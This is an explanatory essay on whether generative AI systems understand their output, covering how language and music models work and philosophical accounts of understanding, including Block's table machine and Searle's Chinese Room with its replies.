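# Do generative AI systems understand what they produce? Arguments and evidence from conversation, law and music

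## How generative models work and what the question asks

Generative models are computer systems that produce new text, sound or images using patterns learned from examples. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to answer, reason and act. Whether such systems understand what they produce is a question in the philosophy of mind and language, but it is now partly empirical too, because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings as well as its output. Sceptics hold that the systems only process representations of words, laws or melodies. Their opponents reply that understanding may consist of the right kind of processing.

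The output is good enough to make the question practical. In an experiment described by Nordqvist (2026) in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, access to an AI drafting assistant improved patent lawyers' drafts, as scored by attorneys who did not know who had used it. In music, the commercial systems Suno and Udio produce full-length songs of professional quality, according to *TrueMuse* (2026). Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, while data from the streaming service Deezer show that 57% of people do have some. In conversation, LLMs "talk just like we do", according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026).

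### How an LLM produces a sentence

Before an LLM processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are strings of characters that may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The splits depend on how often strings occur and can ignore grammar, so none of these pieces is "happy". The usual method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

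The system then uses each token's number to look up a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so their vectors point in nearly the same direction, although nobody has given the system a definition of either. The idea goes back to the linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". The system also adds information about each token's position, since the later steps would otherwise ignore word order.

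The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with an operation called attention, which scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix information from the earlier tokens into the current one. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q holds a "query" vector for each token, K holds the "key" vectors to compare it with, V holds the content to pass along, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the raw scores into weights. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" occurred earlier in the text. After attention, a small network transforms each token's vector separately, and the result goes to the next layer. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI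 model from 2019, has 12 such layers.

After the final layer, the model turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The violin is out of" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three continuations exist. With invented scores, the calculation is as follows.

| Next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
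|---|---|---|---|
| tune | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| reach | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| date | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

Each probability is the number in the third column divided by that column's total, 23.81. The system then picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. If it picks "tune", it appends the word and runs the whole computation again on "The violin is out of tune". If "and" now has a probability of 0.3, the chance of getting "tune and" from the original text is 0.844 × 0.3, or about 0.25. The system can produce a text of any length this way, adding one token per pass until it picks a special token that marks the end.

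Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to calculate these probabilities. They start at random values. The model then works through a collection of text, often trillions of tokens long, and predicts each token from those before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the penalty is 0.17 if the text continued with "tune" and 3.17 if it continued with "date". After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers the penalty. Developers call this stage pretraining.

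### Why "it only predicts the next word" falls short

People often cite the simplicity of this procedure as proof that nothing deeper is going on. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this the deflationary view. They say that for it to be true, LLMs would have to work like the older n-gram models, which count how often short sequences of words occur in a collection of text. Such a model continues "The best pet is a" by looking up how often "dog" and "cat" have followed those words. But most sentences are new, and a sequence absent from the collection gets a count of zero, so engineers have to add fictitious counts to keep the model usable.

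Beckmann and Queloz object that we can infer little from a training objective about how a system meets it. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point by analogy with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction yet has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The analogy shows that a simple objective need not lead to simple processing, but it does not establish that LLMs' processing is sophisticated. Beckmann and Queloz accept that LLMs also memorise passages and exploit shallow statistics. Researchers can determine which mechanism a model uses for a given task only by looking inside it.

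The slogan is also incomplete, because pretraining is only the first stage of training. A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet good at answering questions, so developers train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes highly scored answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the human judges. The model produces several answers to the same problem, the checker marks each as right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Models trained in this way write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

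A 2026 system also includes more than the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the "harness", a program that wraps around an LLM and calls it repeatedly. When the model produces a command to search the web or run code, the harness carries out the command, inserts the result into the text and lets the model continue. Many systems also accept images and sound, which they convert into tokens.

All this changes what the probabilities mean. After pretraining, 0.844 is an estimate of how often human writers would continue with "tune". After reinforcement learning, the probability partly reflects what earned a reward, which may be something few writers would have written. The system still produces one token at a time, so the slogan correctly describes the form of its output, but it is a poor guide to what training has shaped that output to achieve. A sceptic can accept all of this and still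 maintain that the system handles only the form of symbols.

### How music models work

Music models use much of the same technology as language models. Some work with notation. *Text-to-Music Models for Chiptune Video Game Music Generation* (2026) describes systems that treat a piece as a sequence of musical events. One of them adds tokens for MIDI, a digital format for notes and their timing, to the vocabulary of an existing LLM, so that the model can process a melody as it processes text.

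Others generate sound directly. A recording contains tens of thousands of values per second, and predicting them one by one is very slow, so a separate program called a codec first compresses the sound into tokens. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes MusicGen, a widely used system from 2023. Its codec splits sound with 32,000 values per second into frames of 640 values, or 50 frames per second. It represents each frame with four tokens, each of which can take any of 2,048 values. The model therefore produces 200 tokens for a second of music and 6,000 for half a minute. The first token in each frame approximates the sound, and the other three refine it. A decoder then turns the tokens back into audio.

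Diffusion models estimate noise instead of predicting the next token. In training, developers mix a compressed recording h with random noise ε to get αh + σε, where α and σ set the proportions, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate music, the system starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in a series of steps, guided by a description such as "slow piano waltz". Each step revises the whole excerpt at once. In hybrid systems, a language model plans the structure or the melody, and a diffusion model or a similar model produces the sound. Developers also train music models on listeners' preferences, much as they do with LLMs.

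*Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) notes that Suno and Udio, which are among the most popular systems, produce pieces of several minutes with coherent long-term structure but have not disclosed their designs. Outsiders can judge these systems by their songs but have no direct way to find out how they work.

### Two senses of "representation"

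The claim that a model "only processes representations" can mean two very different things. Engineers use "representation" for an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses in producing its behaviour. The metal strip in an old thermostat is a simple example, because it bends with the temperature of the room and its bending switches the heating on or off. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a state inside an LLM that correlates with, say, the mention of a bridge counts as a representation of the bridge only if it also plays a causal role in what the model does about bridges. Researchers can test this by altering the state and checking whether the output changes. The definition does not require awareness, and few people would say that a thermostat feels cold.

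The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer used the word *Vorstellung*, usually translated as "representation", for anything that is present to a subject as an object. The violin that a listener sees and hears is a representation in this sense. A representation cannot exist without a subject, because it is a representation only by being present to one.

Arguments about AI fail when they switch between the two senses of "representation". For example, someone might argue that an LLM has representations of violins, that a representation is always for a subject, and that the LLM must therefore contain a subject. The first premise is true only in the engineer's sense and the second only in Schopenhauer's. The opposite argument fails in the same way. If an LLM is not a subject, then nothing is a representation for it in Schopenhauer's sense, but it may still have internal representations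 and do more than string words together by frequency.

### What understanding would add

Suppose a model has rich internal representations in the engineer's sense. It has states that track violins, strings, pitch and how slack strings make a violin go flat, and it uses them to give good advice on tuning. Now that the two senses are separated, the more exact question is what understanding would add to these representations.

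One answer is that it adds nothing, because understanding consists of having such states and being able to use them well. Another is that the states must have come from the right sort of contact with violins, perhaps through people who have handled them. A third is that the system must consciously experience understanding. People who hold different answers can agree on every fact about a model's behaviour and still disagree about whether it understands, and they need different evidence to change their minds. Performance tests and inspection of the model's internals bear on the first answer. The second depends on how the model was connected to the world during training, and the third on whether machines can have experience at all.

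Conversation, law and music make good test cases because they bring out the differences between these answers. Conversation depends on what the other speaker knows, wants and leaves unsaid. Law depends on rules and the reasons for applying them to a case, all of which people can state in words, so a system that has only text may be missing less there than elsewhere. Music depends on sound and feeling. It is much less clear what a waltz is about than what a contract is about, and it is also unclear what someone who had never heard a waltz could understand of it.

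Output in all three fields is also hard to grade. A checker can mark a calculation right or wrong, but often can't do the same for a legal argument, let alone a consoling remark or a song. Sarath Sanga of Yale Law School, quoted in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, says of law that "two opposing arguments can both be good". Developers in these fields therefore have to rely heavily on the preferences of human judges, or of models that imitate them. When lawyers or listeners approve of the result, the system may have grasped what they care about, or training may only have fitted its output to their taste.

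## What it is to understand something

Philosophers usually start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. A mechanic who understands a car's cooling system sees that a thermostat stuck shut will keep coolant away from the radiator and make the engine overheat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), such a mechanic can also make sense of engines she has never encountered. "Seeing" is a metaphor, and philosophers disagree about what it stands for. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher James Woodward, who traces this kind of seeing to the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" A mechanic could say, for instance, what would happen if the thermostat stuck open instead.

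Understanding in this sense goes beyond knowing facts. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who learns from someone else that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why the house burned down but can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. Memorising is not enough either, since a student who has only memorised last year's exam answers can't solve the same problems with different numbers. Intelligence is a general capacity to think and reason, whereas understanding is always of something in particular, so a brilliant physicist may understand nothing of contract law. Consciousness means having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. A newborn baby can be in pain without understanding anything about it, so consciousness does not guarantee understanding. Whether a system could understand without being conscious is a much harder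 question.

### "System S understands target T"

Chen and colleagues recommend stating every claim about machine understanding in the form "system S understands target T" and specifying both S and T. They distinguish four levels at which one can specify S.

| Level | What it includes | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | A type of architecture or algorithm, before training | Do LLMs understand language? |
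| Trained system | A particular model after training | Does GPT-4 understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained model with access to tools, documents or human help | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step? |
| Distributed system | The model and its resources as one unit | Do GPT-4 and that person together understand logic problems? |

Whether an AI system understands something can depend on what counts as the system. Suppose an AI legal assistant searches a database of cases before it replies, and cites the right precedent. The LLM on its own may contain nothing about that case, even though the LLM with its database handles it well. The answer can also depend on what the system is supposed to understand. "Understands music" could mean that a system can tell which chords usually follow which, or that it can tell how a passage will affect a listener,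 and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### Two ways to predict a fall

Even people who agree on the system and the target can disagree about what "understands" requires. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of past observations and returns the distance recorded for it. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For 2 seconds, it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which slows real objects, so the table can be more accurate for the times it covers. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

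On a model-based account, EQUATION still understands falling objects better. Understanding a subject, on this view, means having the right internal representation of how its parts relate, and EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. If the time doubles, the distance quadruples. LOOK-UP may contain entries that fit this pattern, but nothing in it represents the pattern itself. LOOK-UP's higher score doesn't change this, because a score is only indirect evidence of what is inside a system.

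Critics object that a system could have a representation without using it. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and suggest that we might be reluctant to say this person understands the law. A supporter of the model-based account can reply that an unused state is not a representation in the engineer's sense. The harder problem is to specify which internal states amount to understanding and to find them in something as large as an LLM.

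On an ability-based account, to understand something is to be able to do the right range of things. A precedent is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Someone who can use "bottle" appropriately in different contexts understands the word, whatever goes on in her head. Which of the two programs understands more then depends on what they ought to be able to do. If the test covers everything that matters, LOOK-UP understands more. But researchers who assess abilities usually care about new cases as well. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer if that time is missing from its table. If new cases count, EQUATION understands more on this account too, but here its success on them is what understanding is, rather than just evidence that the program contains a formula.

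The difficulty for ability-based accounts is deciding how far an observed ability extends. EQUATION does well on steel balls in a vacuum and badly on feathers in air. It might understand falling objects in general, or only those that meet little air resistance. More tests can narrow this down, but the number of tests is always finite, which is one reason researchers also look inside systems.

### Where the ability came from

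Either account can carry additional requirements. Under the history requirement, which Chen and colleagues call "etiology-based", a system must have acquired its ability or internal model through the right causal connection to the subject. In their example, an image classifier labels a picture "class 949". The label is connected to strawberries only because people trained the classifier on pictures of them.

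They also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. It has never met another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who thinks the system understands Alex but not Alex B. must be relying on its history, because its internal state would be the same in either case.

The history requirement gives a mixed result for the two programs. If LOOK-UP's entries are measurements of real falls, it has a direct connection to falling objects, including the effects of air resistance, and could count as understanding those falls, though hardly as understanding gravity. The example leaves open where EQUATION's formula came from, but Chen and colleagues take its success as good evidence that real measurements shaped it in some way.

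Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's understanding depends on how they acquired it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Jonathan Kvanvig in which someone with dyslexia reads an error-filled history of the Comanche and happens to misread every error as a truth. Kvanvig holds that the reader can understand the subject, since the resulting picture is accurate and coherent. Duncan Pritchard replies that understanding can't come from that kind of luck and needs a reliable source. LLMs differ from Kvanvig's reader because they learn largely from people who knew what they were writing about, so the question for LLMs is whether this indirect connection to the subject is enough for understanding.

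Under the experience requirement, which Chen and colleagues call "phenomenology-based", a system understands only if there is something it is like for it to understand. This requirement doesn't help to separate LOOK-UP from EQUATION, since nothing in the description of either program suggests that it has experiences. Someone who applied the requirement to every target would deny that either program understands anything.

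### A machine that stores every conversation

LOOK-UP fails on inputs that its table lacks, but a table without gaps would pass every test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined such a table for conversation. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those where one party always replies sensibly. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite. To keep the personality consistent, the programmers might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

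The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and continues in the same way. The machine responds sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

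Block argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, and the same reasoning applies to understanding. Machines need not work as people do, however. Block imagines Martians who trade and exchange films with us but process information quite differently, and he thinks calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. He rules out only processing as elementary as searching a table. John Searle's Chinese Room argument concerns a system that follows rules instead, and it needs a separate answer.

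An obvious objection is the size of the table. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer when the target is a definition, but the table's size still limits what the example shows about evidence. Nobody could build such a table, so a system that keeps up long, unrehearsed conversations must be using a more efficient process, though its behaviour is not good evidence of what that process is. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviourism by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

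### Performance as evidence

If performance constitutes understanding, a high enough test score is sufficient to show that a system understands, but if performance is only evidence of understanding, the strength of that evidence depends on who or what takes the test. Chen and colleagues give the example of the US bar exam, which law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. A high score is evidence that a person understands the law because people who score well usually also have relevant knowledge, experience and abilities. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% without any experience of legal practice, and a machine that scores well may not have the wider abilities that a person with the same score usually has.

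Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a case in which this kind of inference failed. An early language model called BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped predict the correct one. When they altered the test to remove these clues, BERT did little better than chance.

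Mitchell and Krakauer wrote when GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were leading models, so their account of what LLMs can do is out of date, but the disagreement they recorded is still instructive. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The statement didn't define "understand", so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was about the models and how much was about the meaning of the word.

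### Why people care about understanding

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, explain what we would lose by dropping the word "understanding" and only measuring what systems can do. People constantly have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from, and for both they want someone with robust competence, the ability to succeed reliably in varied and unfamiliar situations. But robust competence is hard to observe, since a track record covers few cases, most of them routine.

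Probing for understanding is quicker. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a treatment, or to say what she would do if it failed. Good answers suggest that the doctor has a mental model of how causes, symptoms and treatments depend on one another, and such a model tends to keep working when circumstances change. Queloz and Beckmann therefore see the concept of understanding as a proxy for robust competence. Their account is model-based because it identifies understanding itself with the mental model. Competence can also have other sources. Achilles, for example, owes his success in battle more to strength and reflexes than to any model of combat.

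They then connect understanding with data compression. A model M compresses a set of data D if L(M) + L(D|M) is smaller than L(D), where L(D) is the number of bits needed to store the data as they are, L(M) is the number needed to store the model, and L(D|M) is the number that must be added to the model to recover the data. For example, using invented numbers, storing the distances of 1,000 measured falls at 20 bits each takes 20,000 bits. The formula for falling objects might take 300 bits, plus 6 bits per fall to correct for air resistance and measurement error, for a total of 6,300. The distances can be compressed because they follow a pattern, whereas a list of random numbers can't be.

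L(D|M) equals the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the data. LLM pretraining minimizes this same quantity, so it rewards compression. Some AI researchers conclude that enough compression must produce understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a leading developer of today's models, gives the example of a detective story, arguing that a model needs some grasp of the story's facts, lies and motives to predict how it ends.

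Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding makes compression possible but deny that the two are identical. Johannes Kepler advanced our understanding of the planets when he used patterns in their motion to compress Tycho Brahe's records of their positions into three laws. A stenographer could also shorten the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but this would use only patterns in the notation, and the stenographer would learn nothing about planets. Compression in LLMs might rely only on regularities in the text, or also on regularities in the world that the text describes.

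People also need models that they can remember and explain to others, so they prize short principles. Queloz and Beckmann express the trade-off as minimising L(D|M) + λL(M), where a larger λ gives more weight to simplicity. They expect "opaque understanding" when prediction dominates, as it does in LLMs. Such understanding predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to state or teach. Their account also covers the wise judge or master craftsman who can't put their skill into words because, they argue, a mental model can be tacit. A chess grandmaster's sense of a position shows in her play even if she can't explain it.

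Explanations and answers to what-if questions are less reliable signs of understanding in machines than in people. They indicate understanding because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to keep producing good ones without a mental model. An LLM has learned from a vast number of written explanations, so it might reproduce a principle that it can't apply.

### How much understanding, and how accurate

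Knowledge is usually all or nothing, but people understand things more or less well. In an example from Wei, a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around may count in a classroom as understanding the orbit, but not in an undergraduate seminar. A student who meets the seminar's standard may fall short among astrophysicists. Wei thinks the child's understanding doesn't disappear when the standard rises. *Explicating objectual understanding* combines degrees of understanding with a threshold for saying outright that someone understands. The degree depends on how well the person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified the person is in accepting it.

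Philosophers disagree about how little someone can know about why something happened and still understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bradford Skow's example of someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it was in acid, but has no idea how acid does this. Skow denies that this person understands why the paper turned red. Stephen Grimm objects that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, although few could describe the mechanism. On Grimm's view, an LLM that could only name the correct cause of each event would understand many events a little, while on Skow's it would understand none of them.

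Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding has to be accurate. Those who think it does argue that a false story can produce a strong sense of understanding. A conspiracy theorist may have a tightly connected account of an event and an answer to every what-if question, but few people would say that she understands what happened. On the other side, Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik point out that science relies on deliberate falsehoods, such as frictionless planes. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that there are no long-range forces between molecules, yet it helps physicists understand how gases behave.

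Michael Strevens's explanation brings the two sides closer. On his view, a false assumption can aid understanding by marking a factor that makes no difference to the result. This explains why the gas law helps and the conspiracy theory does not, since the conspiracy theorist is wrong about what caused the event. EQUATION leaves out air resistance, which makes little difference for a steel ball dropped from a table but a large difference for a feather. By this standard, an error in an LLM's internal model of a subject counts against its understanding only if it matters to the question at hand.

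### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, defends the view that understanding depends on consciousness. He focuses on grasping, which many philosophers consider essential to understanding, and argues that conscious experience best explains what grasping adds to belief. His cases involve people who come to grasp something they already believed. Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and is fully informed of the dangers. She quits when a colleague who smokes develops lung cancer, although she has learned nothing new about her own risk. Bourget himself knew from school that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but grasped it better when he pictured a basketball next to an apple seed. Mary, from a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent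 her life in a black-and-white room. She seems not to grasp what redness is until she leaves and sees something red.

The rival theory Bourget considers explains grasping by the role a belief plays in a person's reasoning. It fits Jane well, because what she already believed now affects what she decides, and a system without experiences could in principle change in the same way. Mary is harder to explain, because she could already draw every conclusion about red that physics allows and still seems to have been missing something. But her example concerns the nature of an experience, so it gives little reason to think that understanding a tax code requires experiences.

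Opponents of the experience requirement also point out that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that people can have the feeling without understanding, and can understand without the feeling. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift when they are badly mistaken. These points do not refute Bourget, since conscious grasping need not be a feeling of confidence. A different problem is that people don't stop understanding things when they fall asleep. Bourget answers that a sleeper still grasps something in the sense of being disposed to grasp it consciously when required. A defender of machine understanding can ask why a disposition to reason and act correctly would not be enough.

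The experience requirement is most plausible when the target is another person. A psychologist could map all of Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears and still not understand what it was like to be him. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter lacks an experience. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here, the understanding may consist in an internal model of love, which the experience only produces. If a machine could acquire that model another way, perhaps from what people have written about love, it could understand love without having felt it. But if the experience is part of the understanding, a machine would have to be conscious to understand love.

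## The Chinese Room: symbols, rules and meaning

The best-known argument that computers can't understand what they produce comes from the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines a program whose answers are as good as a native speaker's and argues that running it would still produce no understanding.

Searle argued against a view he called "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no,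 although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the program understood the story.

### The thought experiment

Searle imagines carrying out such a program himself. He knows no Chinese and sees Chinese characters as meaningless squiggles. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the rules the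 program.

In time Searle becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good. But Searle knows that the English stories are about hamburgers, whereas he doesn't even know that the Chinese ones are stories. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he still understands no Chinese. Since the computer has nothing he doesn't have, he concludes that it can't understand Chinese just by running the program either.

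Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He says that he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French, but that the computer does not understand the stories at all.

The idea of a person working through a program by hand is older than Searle's Chinese Room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing wrote a chess program in the 1940s for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know how to play chess. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle's room can follow the rules of any program, while Block's machine looks up stored conversations.

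### The argument in premises

Searle later restated his case as an argument with explicit premises. In the version given by Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, programs are neither the same as minds nor enough to produce them.

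Syntax here is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. A program is syntactic because its rules depend only on the symbols' form. A computer following a typical rule in Turing's theory prints a 0, moves one square to the left and erases a 1, whatever the 0s and 1s stand for. Minds have semantics because thoughts are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. The room supports the third premise because Searle has all the syntax of the Chinese answers but none of their meaning.

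Searle also offers a separate reason for that premise. Suppose he treats the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the rules makes one reading correct, so he infers that the symbols have no meaning of their own. But a reading must fit what the program would have produced from other inputs as well as the actual exchange, and few readings of a complicated program could do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chalmers, Block and others make this point against Searle's later claim that even a wall could count as running a word processor. More than one reading might still meet the requirement.

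In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle calls the third premise a "simple logical truth". Churchland and Churchland (1990) reply in *Could a Machine Think?* that it begs the question. Strong AI is the hypothesis that the right syntactic processes, with the right connections to inputs and outputs, produce meaning, so a premise that denies this already carries, they say, "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion. Their objection is a good one. The premise may be true simply because "syntax" means form considered apart from meaning, but then nothing follows about what a physical machine can do when it runs a program. If it is instead a claim about such machines, it needs evidence, and most of that evidence is the Chinese Room thought experiment itself.

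David Chalmers makes a related point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This reasoning fails because following a recipe has physical effects, which the recipe on paper does not. A running program is a physical process too. Searle answers that the physics of the hardware can't help strong AI, because strong AI holds that the same program would produce a mind on any hardware, even hardware made of beer cans and wire and powered by windmills. His critics can reply that beer cans and silicon chips running the same program must share a pattern of cause and effect, in which each state brings about the next, and that meaning might depend on this pattern rather than on the material. Searle thinks no such pattern is enough, but his case for this rests on the Chinese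 Room thought experiment.

### What Searle does not claim

Searle denies that anything understands solely because it runs the right program. He held that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think, though people often take his argument to show that they can't. In the 1980 paper he says that an artificial brain with nerve cells enough like ours would obviously think, and that other chemistry might work as well. Ten years later he called the question of whether only biological systems can think "up for grabs". He also allows that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that a human brain fits some description of a computer running a program.

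Searle thinks understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain. One of his premises is that brains cause minds. Thirst, for example, arises when a particular molecule acts on neurons in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain. He infers that anything else with a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. He compares the way brains produce minds to digestion. A computer can simulate a stomach in great detail, but the simulation will not digest a pizza, and a simulated rainstorm will not make anyone wet. In his view, a simulation of understanding does not understand anything either.

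The comparison is weaker for activities that consist largely of handling information. A simulated storm can't soak a real street, but a program that simulates a chess player can beat a real opponent. Searle would say that the program can play chess without any grasp of what it is doing, as he says of his adding machine. We can't tell from the examples of pizza and rain whether understanding is more like digestion or winning at chess.

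His critics also ask which of the brain's causal powers matter. Churchland and Churchland observe that an artificial mind wouldn't need some of them, such as the power to smell bad when rotting. Searle must mean the powers relevant to thought, but he doesn't identify them. The Churchlands also mention an artificial retina, built from electronic circuits modelled on a cat's retina, whose output was very similar to the real organ's although it contained no neurochemicals. The device couldn't see, since it had no brain to send its output to, but it shows that some functions of nervous tissue don't require the brain's materials.

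### Who or what would understand?

Searle's critics most often agree that he would not understand Chinese, but say that the whole system would. In this "systems reply", Searle is only the processor in a system that also includes the rules, the Chinese texts and the paper on which he writes intermediate results. The critics argue that his failure to understand Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it. If so, the room no longer supports the premise that syntax is not enough for meaning.

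Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and the texts, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". He also finds it absurd to say that the man doesn't understand Chinese but that the man and some bits of paper together do.

Searle's reply shows that he would not understand Chinese after memorising the program, but it leaves open whether one of the processes he was carrying out would. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, imagines that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch a cricket ball. We could catch the ball without being able to solve a tensor equation ourselves, so a process inside a person may have an ability that the person lacks.

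Searle also objects that the systems reply makes minds too common. We can describe his stomach as taking in information, processing it by a program and producing an output, but nobody thinks that his stomach understands anything. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that all information processing involves understanding. A supporter of the systems reply can require much more, such as the ability to answer new questions about a story, which no stomach can do. Searle says that the Chinese symbols, too, carry information only for the people outside the room, but that is the point in dispute.

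Marvin Minsky and others gave a second reply in 1980, arguing that the understanding belongs to a "virtual mind" that the running program creates. This mind would be distinct from both the man and the physical system, much as one games console can produce two characters with different abilities. On this view, Searle was wrong to assume that if running a program produces understanding, whatever runs the program must be what understands.

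The philosopher David Cole supports the virtual mind reply by imagining questions that people outside the room might ask in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle. The same program might answer questions in Korean as someone with different memories who denies knowing any Chinese. Cole argues that two minds with incompatible beliefs can't both be identical to the man in the room.

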